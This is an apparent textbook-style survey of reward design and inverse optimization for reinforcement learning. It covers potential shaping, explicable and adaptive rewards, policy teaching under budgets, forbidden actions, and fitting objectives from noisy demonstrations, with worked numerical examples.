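So far, the agent has known its environment and been able to work out a good policy. Many artificial agents learn by trial and error instead, and for them two rewards with the same optimal policy can give very different results. The rewards (1, 0, 3, 0) make the target policy optimal with a margin of 0.5, but in state 1 the agent gets 1 for staying and 0 for moving, so it will prefer to stay until it learns the value of state 2. Multiplying the rewards by 100 raises the margin to 50, but the immediate rewards still favour the wrong action.

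*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies how to choose rewards that speed up learning. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal has nothing to learn from until it reaches the goal by chance, and in the worst case the learning time grows exponentially with the delay. Devidze notes that optimization-based methods can make a chosen policy optimal, but that how they affect learning speed is still an open question.

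Potential shaping can remove the delay entirely. If V is the value of each state under an optimal policy, the designer replaces each reward with

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

For the rewards (1, 0, 3, 0), the values are 3 and 6, and the shaped rewards are (−0.5, 0, 0, −4.5). Each target action now has a reward of 0, and every other action has an immediate penalty equal to its full long-run loss, so an agent that looks only at the immediate reward chooses correctly. But the designer has to know V, which means solving the task first. Almost every state also ends up with its own reward, which would make the reward function hard for a person to read or check.

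Devidze therefore looks for an "explicable" reward, which is both informative and sparse. The method, first published in 2021 with Radanovic, Kamalaruban and Singla, measures how soon the rewards reveal the right action. Let Q_h(s, a) count only the reward for action a in state s and the discounted rewards from the next h steps under the target policy π. The advantage visible within h steps is

δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a).

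The method compares this with δ*(s, a), the full long-run advantage under the original reward. When there is one target policy, the informativeness of a reward is

− Σ max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a)),

where the sum runs over a chosen set of horizons h, all states and all suboptimal actions. The highest possible score is 0, which the shaped reward achieves. For (1, 0, 3, 0) with horizons 0 and 1, the score is −3. At horizon 0, the visible advantage of the target action falls short by 1.5 in each state, and at horizon 1 there is no shortfall.

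The designer maximizes this score while allowing non-zero rewards only in the goal states and in at most B other states. The new reward must also keep the target policy optimal, with a margin in each state at least as large as the smallest margin under the original reward. If the designer has already chosen the B states, this is a concave maximization problem with linear constraints, so standard software can solve it. Otherwise, a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the state that raises the score most. For a slightly modified score, and under some technical assumptions, Devidze proves that the greedy choice achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−ρ) of the best improvement, where ρ depends on the problem and a small ρ makes the guarantee weak.

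Devidze tested several designed rewards on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, where the original reward was 10 for reaching a goal in the corner. An agent learned from each designed reward by Q-learning, over 40 runs, and was always judged by the original reward. A handmade reward gave +1 or −1 for the agent's actions at five important cells, such as the doorways, and led the agent to a suboptimal policy. When the optimization method set the rewards for the same cells, the agent learned the right behaviour. It did about as well with only three extra cells, chosen automatically. This is good evidence that the sizes of the rewards need calculating even when the subgoals are sensible.

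In the other test, the agent had to pick up a key near one end of a line and carry it to a goal near the other end. Since the agent's position could be any point on the line, Devidze divided the line into short segments and designed the reward for those segments. The agent failed to learn the task from the original reward, but learned it with rewards in the goal states and five other states. The method assigned a large reward for picking up the key, although nobody had specified the key as a subgoal.

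These results come from small navigation tasks, and the designer needed an optimal policy to calculate the rewards. The method makes most sense when the designer cannot copy that policy into the learner, for example when the learner is a person using an educational game or a training simulator, or when someone has to inspect the reward for faults.

The most helpful reward also depends on what the learner already does, so a later method in the thesis redesigns the reward during training. It favours rewards that rank actions in the same order as the target policy's long-run values, and gives most weight to states that both the learner and the target policy visit often. Devidze proves that, for a simplified learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, the number of redesigns needed to reach an optimal policy grows at most linearly with the number of actions.

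In the four-room grid, learning was faster with the adaptive rewards than with the fixed explicable reward, and the advantage was greater for a group of learners that started with different bad habits at the doorways. But the adaptive method requires the designer to know the learner's current policy as well as the target.

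## Designing for a set of acceptable behaviours

Most of the methods so far start from a single target policy, but designers often have a less specific goal. The council in the tanker example may accept any route that keeps the chemicals out of the town. A teacher may want a pupil to learn as much as possible but have no view on which study habits would achieve this.

Accepting more behaviours cannot make the best available reward worse, because any reward that works for one acceptable target still works. But it usually makes the best reward much harder to find.

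### One target or many

Suppose the official in the feed problem wants the farmer to buy only one kind of feed and does not mind which. The farmer can meet the animals' needs with 4 sacks of grain, 7 sacks of beans, or a mix of 2 sacks of grain and 1 of beans. Grain alone is cheapest if a sack of beans costs at least twice as much as a sack of grain, and beans alone are cheapest if a sack of grain costs at least three times as much as a sack of beans. Prices of 1 for grain and 4 for beans work, and so do prices of 4 for grain and 1 for beans. But their average, 2.5 for each, does not work, because the mix is then cheapest.

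The compatible set of a single target is convex, so the average of two compatible objectives is also compatible. With several acceptable targets, the designer can use any objective in the union of their compatible sets, but this union may not be convex. Linear programming requires a convex set, so it cannot search a non-convex union all at once.

Buchheim and Duer note that a finite list of targets is essentially no harder than a single target, because one can solve the problem for each target and keep the best answer. This becomes impractical when the list is long. An MDP with 100 states, 3 actions and one forbidden action in each state has 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable policies, or about 10³⁰.

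A partial inverse problem specifies the acceptable decisions indirectly, by fixing some components of the decision and leaving the rest free. Chan and colleagues give the example of a road network where traffic is known on only some roads. The task is to find an objective that makes at least one decision with the fixed components optimal and is as close as possible to the reference objective. The complementary slackness condition λ·(Ax − b) = 0 is no longer linear, because it now multiplies unknown weights by an unknown decision. One remedy is to use yes-or-no variables, as in the network defender's problem, but the resulting mixed-integer programme can take exponentially long to solve.

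Forbidding an action in an MDP is also a partial inverse problem, because it fixes the occupancy of one state-action pair at zero and leaves the others free. In the two-state example, suppose the designer forbids staying in state 1. If the rewards (stay in 1, move from 1, stay in 2, move from 2) are (4, 0, 10, 0), the agent moves to state 2 and stays there. If they are (4, 0, 0, 15), it goes back and forth, which is also acceptable. But the agent takes the forbidden action, staying in state 1, under the average of the two reward vectors, (4, 0, 5, 7.5).

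Even simple partial problems can be hard. Buchheim and Duer proved that if the designer requires just one variable of a linear programme to be zero, deciding whether any permitted objective achieves this is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the limits on the objective, since without them the designer could penalise only that variable. The problem is also manageable when the designer fixes nearly every variable. If the linear programme has equality constraints and non-negative variables, as it does for occupancies, one can guess which of the unfixed variables are zero, and the remaining conditions are then linear. Ten unfixed variables require at most 1,024 such guesses.

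### Some, all or exactly the acceptable behaviours

A designer with several acceptable behaviours also has to decide which of them must be optimal. *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization* studies this question for problems such as choosing the cheapest set of links that connects a network. A planner who wants a network that uses only permitted links could require that at least one such network be among the cheapest, that all such networks be among the cheapest, or that they be the only cheapest ones.

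Finding the smallest total change is NP-hard for the "at least one" version. The proof uses the Steiner tree problem, which is to find the cheapest way to connect some of the places in a network. The two stricter versions can be solved in polynomial time. If every permitted network must be among the cheapest, the costs must lie in the intersection of all the compatible sets, which is convex because each set is convex, and the planner no longer has to choose a target. The "at least one" version also becomes easy if the planner minimizes the largest change instead of the total change. An optimal solution then lowers the cost of every permitted link and raises the cost of every other link, all by the same amount.

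Internet routing often needs the "exactly these" version. *Algorithms for Inverse Optimization Problems* (Ahmadian, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) considers an administrator who wants to spread traffic over certain paths to avoid congestion. Routers send traffic along the shortest paths, using link lengths that the administrator sets. The lengths must be positive whole numbers, and one common protocol caps them at 63, so the aim is to keep the largest length as small as possible. In the tanker's network, if every road has length 1, the town route and the bypass each have length 2 and the route over the link road has length 3, so the first two are the only shortest routes.

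Requiring the lengths to be whole numbers makes this harder because rounding can break the ties between the chosen paths or let another path join them. Ahmadian and colleagues solved the problem exactly in polynomial time when all traffic has the same origin and destination. With several origin-destination pairs whose chosen paths share no junctions, their algorithm finds lengths whose maximum is at most 1 above the smallest possible. Finding the exact minimum in this case is NP-hard. If the paths can share junctions, even guaranteeing a result less than 1.5 times the minimum is NP-hard. A designer who has to store rewards as small integers would face similar rounding problems.

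### Paying for results

In value-based teaching, an interested party has its own reward for what the agent does. It looks for incentives within a budget that lead the agent to the policy with the highest value under that reward, instead of listing acceptable policies.

Suppose a teacher has 4 gold stars to give a pupil. Doing practice problems is worth 5 to the teacher, and the pupil wants 3 stars for it. Reading ahead is worth 4 and checking homework is worth 3, and the pupil wants 2 stars for each. If the teacher rewards practice problems, the most valuable habit, the 1 star left is too few for either of the others, so the total value is 5. Rewarding the other two habits instead uses all 4 stars and gives a total value of 7.

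This is the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to get the most value within a weight limit, and it is NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, used it to prove that value-based teaching is also NP-hard. They turn any knapsack problem into an MDP where the agent decides whether to take each item in turn. Taking item i, with weight cᵢ and value vᵢ, leads to a state where the agent's reward is −cᵢγ⁻ⁱ and the party's is vᵢγ⁻ⁱ. The factor γ⁻ⁱ cancels the discounting, so the agent loses cᵢ in total and the party gains vᵢ. Without incentives, the agent takes nothing. An incentive of cᵢγ⁻ⁱ in that state is just enough to make taking the item worthwhile, and it uses up cᵢ of the budget. Finding the best incentives therefore means finding the best set of items, so a fast method for every teaching problem would also solve every knapsack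 problem quickly.

To solve problems of moderate size, Zhang and Parkes wrote a mixed-integer programme. It has a variable X(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Exactly one action in each state has the value 1. If Q(s, a) is the agent's value for an action with the incentives included, the conditions are

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a),
V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)).

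When X(s, a) is 1, these conditions force V(s) to equal Q(s, a), so a must be a best action for the agent. When X(s, a) is 0, the constant M is large enough that the second condition has no effect. The same device calculates the party's total reward and total payments under whichever policy the X variables describe. The programme maximizes the party's total reward while keeping the payments within the budget. Another constraint can require a small margin, so that the solution does not rely on the agent breaking ties in the party's favour.

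M should be as small as possible, because an unnecessarily large value usually slows the solver. Zhang and Parkes set it to (Δ_max + max R − min R)/(1 − γ), where Δ_max is the largest payment allowed in a state. If the agent's rewards range from 0 to 4 and payments go up to 5, M is 18 for a discount factor of 0.5 but 900 for 0.99. Their method handled problems with 20 states and 5 actions, which have about 95 trillion policies but need only 100 yes-or-no variables. They left open whether the problem is still hard when there is no budget and the party maximizes its reward minus what it pays.

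### When approximation works

Some teaching problems, like the knapsack problem, are NP-hard but easy to approximate well. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives efficient algorithms for two classes of these problems. The interested party, called the principal, can add non-negative bonuses to state-action pairs. The budget B limits the sum of all bonuses offered, including those the agent never collects.

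In one of their examples, nothing is random, the budget is 1, and the agent chooses a path. Three of the paths matter.

| Path | Agent's total | Principal's total | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Principal's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Even if the principal spent its whole budget on its favourite path, the agent would still take the path it prefers itself. The best use of the budget is a bonus of 1 for the compromise path.

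When nothing is random, the necessary bonus is again what the agent gives up by switching. The algorithm for deterministic problems with a fixed number of steps, H, uses this fact. It works backwards from the last step, listing the pairs of total rewards that the agent and the principal can get from each state and discarding any pair that another pair beats for both of them. At the start state, it picks the pair with the highest total for the principal among those where the agent gives up at most the budget B. It rounds rewards to multiples of a small number ε to keep the lists short. If the rewards are already multiples of ε, the answer is exact. Otherwise, the principal may need an extra Hε of budget and may lose up to Hε of reward.

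The other algorithm is for "stochastic trees", where outcomes can be random but each state can be reached from only one earlier state. As in policy teaching, the bonuses that use the least budget leave the agent's value in every state unchanged. The budget needed to change the agent's action in one state therefore does not depend on the bonuses further down the tree. The algorithm starts at the ends of the branches and works out the best result for each possible amount of budget, then divides the budget between branches as it moves up. With a budget of B(1 + α), the principal gets at least as much as it would from the best solution with budget B, however the agent breaks ties. Halving α multiplies the bound on the running time by eight.

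This method fails when several paths lead to the same state, because each path could assign that state a different budget. Standard methods that adjust the bonuses in small steps also have trouble, because a small change in the bonuses can abruptly change the agent's policy and therefore the principal's reward.

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested the deterministic algorithm on 10,000 random problems, each with five layers of 10 states and 10 actions per state. Its results approached the true optimum as ε shrank. But the agent's and principal's rewards were independent random numbers, so the test measures the algorithm's accuracy and gives little idea of how much a budget helps a principal whose interests are strongly opposed to the agent's.

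### Forbidding actions

A designer who can change rewards freely can make the agent avoid every forbidden action, without any search, by setting large enough fines for those actions, as in Gan and colleagues' scheme. The other rewards are unchanged, so the agent follows the best acceptable policy under the original reward.

The problem becomes hard when the designer also wants to change the reward as little as possible. In admissible policy teaching, Banihashem and colleagues minimize

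‖r − r̂‖ − λρ,

where r̂ is the original reward, the distance is the L2 distance, ρ is the agent's score under the original reward, and λ sets how much the score matters. The score is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ. Every deterministic policy that scores within ε of the best under the new reward must be acceptable, and the designer assumes that the agent picks the worst of them. A policy is acceptable if it takes no forbidden action in any state it visits.

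They proved that even a rough approximation is NP-hard to compute in general. Suppose the score does not matter, so λ = 0, and let N be the number of state-action pairs. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems where a change of size ξ is enough from problems where the change must be larger than ξ√(N^(1−p)). Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a change within roughly √N times the smallest one. The proof encodes the problem of choosing triples from a list so that every item appears exactly once.

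This negative result is much stronger than the one for value-based teaching. The two do not conflict, because Ben-Porat and colleagues restrict the environment and allow a slightly larger budget, whereas Banihashem and colleagues allow any environment but no forbidden behaviour.

Banihashem and colleagues then replaced the problem with a surrogate in which the designer picks one acceptable policy and makes it outperform every policy that behaves differently in the states the chosen policy visits. Any solution to the surrogate is also a valid solution to the original problem. The surrogate's optimal value is at most (ε/μ)√N worse than the original's, where μ is the smallest positive share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state. The surrogate is still NP-hard, but the designer can search over policies, because finding a nearly optimal reward for any one policy is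 a convex problem.

When the agent's actions do not affect which states come next, the surrogate has a simple exact solution. Take a single state with two forbidden actions, worth 5 and 4, and one allowed action, worth 2. The allowed action must end up at least 1 ahead. The solution lowers both forbidden rewards to a common level x and raises the allowed one to x + 1, where

(5 − x) + (4 − x) = (x + 1) − 2.

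This gives x = 10/3, so the forbidden rewards fall to 3.33 and the allowed one rises to 4.33. The cuts add up to the increase because the designer is minimizing the sum of squared changes. If the cuts added up to more than the increase, raising x slightly would reduce that total. The change has an L2 size of about 2.94, compared with 4 if the designer only raises the allowed reward and 5 if the designer only lowers the forbidden ones. A third forbidden action worth 3 would keep its reward because it is already below 3.33.

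The surrogate can also require unnecessary changes. Suppose two allowed actions are worth 2 and 1.8, and the only forbidden action is worth 0. Both allowed actions already beat the forbidden one by more than 1, so the original problem with λ = 0 requires no change. The surrogate still widens the gap between the allowed actions, raising the first to 2.4 and lowering the second to 1.4.

### Choosing the behaviour first

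One shortcut is to find the best acceptable behaviour first, and then the smallest change to the reward that induces it. Both stages are easy to solve. The designer deletes the forbidden actions, solves the ordinary forward problem, and uses the result as the target in the single-target problem.

The shortcut is optimal when changes to the reward are not penalized. It is also optimal for the surrogate when actions do not affect which states come next. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the allowed action with the highest immediate reward then also needs the smallest reward change to induce, so the same policy is best by both measures. *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization* reports that the shortcut also works for connecting a network while keeping the largest single change as small as possible. The planner can target the minimum-weight network that uses only permitted links.

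In other cases, the best behaviour may cost much more to induce than one that is nearly as good. A budget makes this worse, since the shortcut may lead to a behaviour the principal can't afford to induce. In the three-path example, the shortcut would lead to the principal's favourite path and leave the principal with 2 instead of 3.5.

Banihashem and colleagues' local search starts from the shortcut's answer and tries to improve it. It goes through the states that the current policy visits, beginning with those where the policy's action loses the most long-run value compared with the unrestricted optimum. In each state, it temporarily forbids that action too, finds the best remaining policy, and estimates how much the rewards must change to induce it. If the objective improves, the search adopts the new policy, keeps the extra prohibition and starts again. It stops when no single extra prohibition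 helps. Each improvement shrinks the set of acceptable policies, so the search always ends.

They tested it on three small navigation tasks, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The table gives the surrogate's objective value, where lower is better. The "cheap policy" method picks an acceptable policy that minimises the largest loss of long-run value in any visited state.

| Task | Forbidden actions | Shortcut | Cheap policy | Local search |
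|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | Stepping onto the edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked actions | Entering one of three goals | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | Walking on the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

On the cliff task, the best acceptable policy was also the best compromise, so the local search left it unchanged. In the second task, the three goals were worth 50, 10 and 5, and the goal worth 50 was off limits. The shortcut directed the agent to the goal worth 10. The local search directed it to the goal worth 5, because the designer then mainly had to make up the difference between 10 and 5. In the grass and mud task, the local search also sent the agent to a different goal from the shortcut's, which earned less but required a smaller change to the rewards.

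The local search can never do worse than the shortcut it starts from, so what matters is how much it improves on it, and results from three small grids are weak evidence of the gain elsewhere. The "cheap policy" result on the cliff task shows the risk of defining a task only by what is forbidden. The agent moved back and forth between the starting cell and the one below it, which broke no rules but never reached the goal.

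## Working from noisy or inconsistent examples

Designers often find it easier to demonstrate the behaviour they want than to specify it. They can then look for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal. But demonstrators make mistakes and measurements contain errors, so there may be no useful reward that makes every demonstration optimal.

Suppose a machine has two dials that go from 0 to 1. The designer assumes the reward is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the settings and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. On three occasions, an experienced operator chooses (0.9, 1), (1, 0.8) and (0.95, 0.9). If both weights are positive, the only optimal setting is (1, 1), which the operator never chose. Weights of (1, 0) make every setting with x₁ = 1 optimal, which explains only (1, 0.8). Similarly, weights of (0, 1) explain only (0.9, 1). Only a reward of zero would explain all three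 choices, and it is useless because it makes every setting optimal.

The designer therefore has to settle for weights that make the demonstrations nearly optimal, and the answer depends on how one measures "nearly".

### Three measures of error

A loss function measures how badly a candidate objective explains an observed decision x̂. The designer chooses the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss. In the table, f(x, θ) is the objective that the agent minimizes and the constraints gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 are known.

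| Loss | Formula | Difficulty of fitting |
|---|---|---|
| KKT residual | smallest value of ‖∇f(x̂, θ) + Σ λⱼ∇gⱼ(x̂)‖ + ‖(λ₁g₁(x̂), …, λₘgₘ(x̂))‖ over λ ≥ 0 | Convex in common cases |
| Suboptimality | f(x̂, θ) − min f(x, θ) | Convex in common cases |
| Distance | smallest value of ‖x̂ − x‖² over the decisions x that are optimal under θ | NP-hard in general |

The common cases are those where the objective is a weighted sum of known functions and only the weights are unknown.

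The KKT residual, which Chan and colleagues credit to Keshavarz and colleagues (2011), measures how far the observed decision is from satisfying the KKT conditions for optimality. The suboptimality loss measures how much worse the observed decision is than the best one under the candidate objective. Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, proposed it because it has a direct meaning, unlike the KKT residual, and is still easy to minimize. If the forward problem is the same linear programme every time, one small linear programme finds the best fit, with a single list of dual weights λ for all the observations. The distance loss, which Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) studied in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, compares the observed decision with the nearest one that the candidate objective predicts.

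In the dial example, the best possible reward is 1, so the suboptimality of a setting is w₁(1 − x₁) + w₂(1 − x₂). On average, the operator sets the first dial 0.05 below 1 and the second 0.1 below 1. The average suboptimality is therefore 0.05w₁ + 0.1w₂, which is lowest at weights of (1, 0). The KKT residual gives the same answer if one measures both of its parts by the sum of absolute values.

This reward is poor because it makes a whole edge of the square optimal, including (1, 0), although the operator never turned the second dial below 0.8. It is also unstable, because swapping the operator's errors on the two dials would change the best weights to (0, 1), and the agent would then have no reason to turn up the first dial. Chan and colleagues describe the general problem. When the constraints are the same for every observation, some best-fitting linear objective is always perpendicular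 to a single constraint boundary, so a small change in the data can switch the answer from one boundary to another.

The distance loss does no better here. Its average is 0.004 for weights of (1, 0), 0.017 for (0, 1) and 0.021 for any two positive weights. It measures the distance to the nearest optimal decision, so an objective with many tied optimal decisions has an advantage. According to Chan and colleagues, Gupta and Zhang (2022) proposed counting only the corners of the permitted region. That removes the advantage in this example, but all the weights then have the same loss, so the designer still needs another way to choose.

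### Predicting decisions and recovering parameters

Aswani and colleagues distinguish two desirable properties a method can have as the amount of data grows. A method is *risk consistent* if its prediction error approaches the lowest that any objective in the chosen family can achieve. It is *estimation consistent* if its estimated parameters approach the true ones, which only makes sense if the family contains the true objective.

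They proved that minimizing the distance loss is risk consistent if the forward objective is strictly convex, so that each situation has a single best decision. For other convex problems, they proved a weaker version that allows slightly suboptimal predictions. Estimation consistency requires more:

- the errors must average to zero and be independent of the situation;
- any wrong parameters must predict different decisions in situations that actually occur;
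- the optimal decision must almost always be unique.

The dial example does not meet the last two conditions. It has only one situation, all positive weights predict the same decision, and weights of (1, 0) predict a whole edge of possible decisions. More observations of the same machine would not fix this.

Aswani and colleagues also proved that minimizing the KKT residual is inconsistent in both senses. The same is true of a method by Bertsimas and colleagues (2015), whose loss is the largest value of ∇f(x̂, θ)·(x̂ − x) over permitted decisions x. For linear objectives, this equals the suboptimality loss. These methods are inconsistent because they measure errors in the value of the objective, whereas noise affects the decisions.

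One of their tests shows how this leads to a wrong answer. An agent chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimize (θ + u)x, where u is a known input that varies between −1 and 1. The true θ is 1, so θ + u is never negative and the agent always chooses −1. The observer sees −1 + e, where e is random noise. The suboptimality of this observation is (θ + u)e when θ + u is positive, so reducing θ makes the same noise look less suboptimal. Positive and negative errors can't cancel out if the method counts every violation as positive. With 1,000 observations, the estimate of θ was wrong by 0.82 on average when Aswani and colleagues minimized the KKT residual, by 0.48 with Bertsimas and colleagues' method, and by less than 0.001 with the distance loss.

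Curved objectives create a further bias. Aswani and colleagues modelled people who set an office thermostat as minimizing

θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)²,

where x is the chosen temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, limited to between 70 and 76, and u is the outside temperature. The first term represents saving energy and the second comfort. Random noise with variance σ² adds θ₁σ² to the average value of the first term, so minimizing suboptimality tends to make θ₁ too small, as if people cared less about energy than they do.

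They fitted this model to 1,000 settings of a real thermostat in a building at Berkeley and tested it on 14,500 others. The average squared error was 1.31 with the distance loss and about 2.2 with each of the other two methods, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.1 and 1.5 degrees. This is good evidence that using the distance loss can improve predictions in practice, but it doesn't show whether the estimated preferences are correct, because nobody knows the true ones.

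Consistency is also a poor guide to how well a method predicts from small samples. In a simulation where the fitted model had the wrong form, the KKT method predicted slightly better than the distance method with 10 observations, but with 1,000 its excess error was almost eight times the distance method's.

### Why the distance loss is hard to minimize

Evaluating the distance loss requires solving the forward problem for each candidate θ, so fitting is a nested optimization problem. The loss can also jump as θ changes. In a linear problem, for example, a tiny rotation of the objective can move the optimum from one corner of the feasible region to another. Aswani and colleagues proved that the fitting problem is NP-hard even when every forward problem is convex.

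They proposed two algorithms. The first tries a grid of values for θ and solves a convex problem for each. It is practical only for up to four or five parameters, since a grid with 100 values for each of five parameters has 10 billion points. The second averages the decisions observed in similar situations, which removes much of the noise, and then minimizes the suboptimality of the averages. Like the first, it is consistent, though under stronger assumptions, so suboptimality is a reasonable loss once the data are clean. The second algorithm can handle many more parameters, but they expect it to need more data.

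Esfahani and colleagues give another justification for using it. If the objective curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction, then

suboptimality ≥ (γ/2) × squared distance,

so a decision with a low suboptimality loss must be close to the predicted one. Linear objectives have γ = 0, and the guarantee disappears. With dial weights of 0.99 and 0.01, for example, the setting (1, 0) is only 0.01 worse than the optimum but is as far from it as the second dial allows.

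### Making the fit more stable

Several methods make the fit less sensitive to errors by changing the loss or how they combine the losses. The table shows the weights they produce for the dials.

| Method | Weights | Optimal settings |
|---|---|---|
| Average suboptimality | (1, 0) | All with x₁ = 1 |
| Median suboptimality | (1, 0) | All with x₁ = 1 |
| Largest suboptimality | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 1) |
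| Distributionally robust, radius 0.1 | (0.69, 0.31) | (1, 1) |
| Augmented suboptimality | (0.53, 0.47) | (1, 1) |

Quantile methods minimize the median loss, or another percentile of the loss, instead of the average. Chan and colleagues report that Shahmoradi and Lee (2021) used this approach to limit the influence of outliers. It needs a yes-or-no variable for each observation, recording whether the loss is below the percentile, which makes it slow on large data sets. It doesn't help with the dials because none of the three observations is an outlier. Another drawback, noted by Esfahani and colleagues, is that more objectives can achieve a perfect score because an objective no longer has to explain all the data.

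Minimizing the largest loss suits a demonstrator who is never far from optimal, but a single bad demonstration can determine the answer. Esfahani and colleagues use this method to estimate the smallest δ for which every observation is within δ of the best possible value. For the dials, δ is about 0.067. They suggest the bounded rationality loss if the designer already knows δ. This loss subtracts δ from the suboptimality and counts any negative result as zero.

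Distributionally robust fitting allows for the possibility that the observations are unrepresentative. Esfahani and colleagues consider every probability distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed data. This distance is the least average amount by which one has to move the observations to turn one distribution into the other. They then choose the objective with the lowest loss under the worst of these distributions. For the dials, with ordinary straight-line distance and a radius of ε, the worst case is that every setting moves by ε in the direction that loses the most reward. The designer therefore minimizes

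0.05w₁ + 0.1w₂ + ε√(w₁² + w₂²).

The last term is smallest when the weights are equal. If ε is at most 0.05, the answer is still (1, 0), but a larger ε makes both weights positive.

If the radius is large enough, the loss in new situations will, with high probability, be no higher than the calculated worst-case loss. But the radius has to cover both the noise and the sampling error, and in the theorem the allowance for sampling error shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows. When the situation and the decision together consist of ten numbers, halving that allowance can take about 1,000 times as much data. The fitting problem is convex when the objective is linear and the fit uses the suboptimality loss. In the experiments, the robust fits often did better on new data than earlier methods.

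Scroccaro and colleagues, who proposed the incenter, adapted it to inconsistent data. Their augmented suboptimality loss for an agent that minimizes f is

max [f(x̂, θ) − f(x, θ) + d(x̂, x)],

where the maximum is over all permitted decisions x and d is a measure of distance. Without d, this is the ordinary suboptimality loss. With d, an alternative has to be worse than the demonstration by at least the distance between them to avoid adding to the loss. Weights of (1, 0) do badly on this test because they make the setting (1, 0) optimal although it is far from everything the operator did. If d is the larger of the differences on the two dials, the best weights are (0.525, 0.475), and swapping the errors changes them only to (0.475, 0.525).

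This loss is probably the best starting point for a designer, because it is convex in common cases and directly penalizes rewards under which very different behaviour ties with the example. It does not correct for noise, and the result depends on the choice of d. If an example breaks the constraints, the loss can be negative, and Scroccaro and colleagues suggest counting it as zero.

With many demonstrations, or many alternatives to each one, even a convex problem can be too large to solve directly. Scroccaro and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that, at each step, picks a random example, solves its forward problem approximately, and adjusts θ. After T steps, its expected error is a term proportional to 1/√T plus the average error of the approximate solutions. Chan and colleagues also describe inverse online learning, in which examples arrive one at a time and the estimate changes with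 each.

With any method, the designer should check how much better the chosen objective fits than the alternatives. Chan, Lee and Terekhov proposed formal goodness-of-fit measures for linear problems in 2019. In the dial example, the average suboptimality is 0.05 for the best weights and 0.075 for equal weights. With only three observations, that difference is too small to justify ignoring the second dial.

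### Pooling repeated observations

In the dial example, the operator faces the same problem each time, so all three observations could be attempts at one best setting. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) studies this case. Standard methods based on the distance loss estimate a separate optimal decision for each observation, so the inverse problem grows with the number of observations. The pooled method estimates a single decision for all of them.

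With squared errors, only the average of the observations matters. The estimate ẑ is the decision closest to this average among those that some permitted objective makes optimal. If the errors average to zero, then

expected distance from ẑ to the true decision ≤ 2σ/√K,

where K is the number of observations and σ² is the expected squared size of an error. The proof is short. The true decision is itself one of the candidates, so ẑ is at least as close to the average as the true decision is. The distance from ẑ to the true decision is therefore at most twice the distance from the average to the true decision, which is at most σ/√K in expectation.

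The method is also fast. In linear problems with 50 variables and 10,000 observations, it took a median of 8 milliseconds with squared errors and 8 seconds with absolute errors. The standard mixed-integer method reached its 10-minute limit with only 100 observations.

The recovered objectives were much worse than the recovered decisions. In problems with 10 variables, each between −10 and 10, the median total error of the recovered decision fell from 1.5 with 10 observations to 0.06 with 10,000. When Ahmadi and colleagues instead optimized the recovered objective, the median error was between 66 and 81. That objective made a whole face of the permitted region optimal, so the solver could choose any corner of that face. The weights of (1, 0) in the dial example have the same fault.

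A designer should therefore use the pooled decision as a target and choose the reward separately, with a margin. Ahmadi and colleagues add a step that helps by moving the estimate to a nearby corner, unless this makes the fit to the data much worse. With 10 variables and squared errors, this step found the exact corner in 75% of cases with 10 observations and in every case with 1,000 or more. With 50 variables, the success rate ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the number of observations. Knowing the corner determines the full set of objectives compatible with it, but more observations of the same decision cannot narrow that set.

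The average dial setting is (0.95, 0.9), and the pooled estimate is the nearest point on an edge, (1, 0.9). Moving to the corner (1, 1) would increase the total squared error by 0.03. Ahmadi and colleagues' rule allows an increase of only about 0.009 here, so the estimate stays at (1, 0.9).

If the operator was aiming for (1, 1), this estimate is wrong, and more data would not correct it. The dials cannot go above 1, so every error is a shortfall and the errors cannot average to zero. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that their estimate may not approach the true decision when every recorded decision satisfies the constraints.

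Reward designers will often have this problem, because anything an agent does in an MDP amounts to some policy, so behaviour that includes mistakes is still a possible behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state example means to move from state 1 to state 2 and stay there, but accidentally stays in state 1 on 10% of attempts to leave. Averaging thousands of demonstrations will not remove this error. Taking the most common action in each state recovers the intended policy.

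### Several imperfect demonstrators

That remedy fails if the most common action is wrong, or if different demonstrators are good at different parts of the task. Kim and colleagues offer a method for this case that needs no optimal demonstrator. The designer declares a limit εₖ on how far demonstrator k falls short of the best possible total reward, and keeps every reward that is consistent with all the limits. A reward r qualifies if some state values v satisfy all the Bellman inequalities and

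average of v over the starting states − total reward of demonstrator k ≤ εₖ for every k.

These conditions are linear in r and v. They extend the strong-duality test for a single optimal policy, in which ε is zero.

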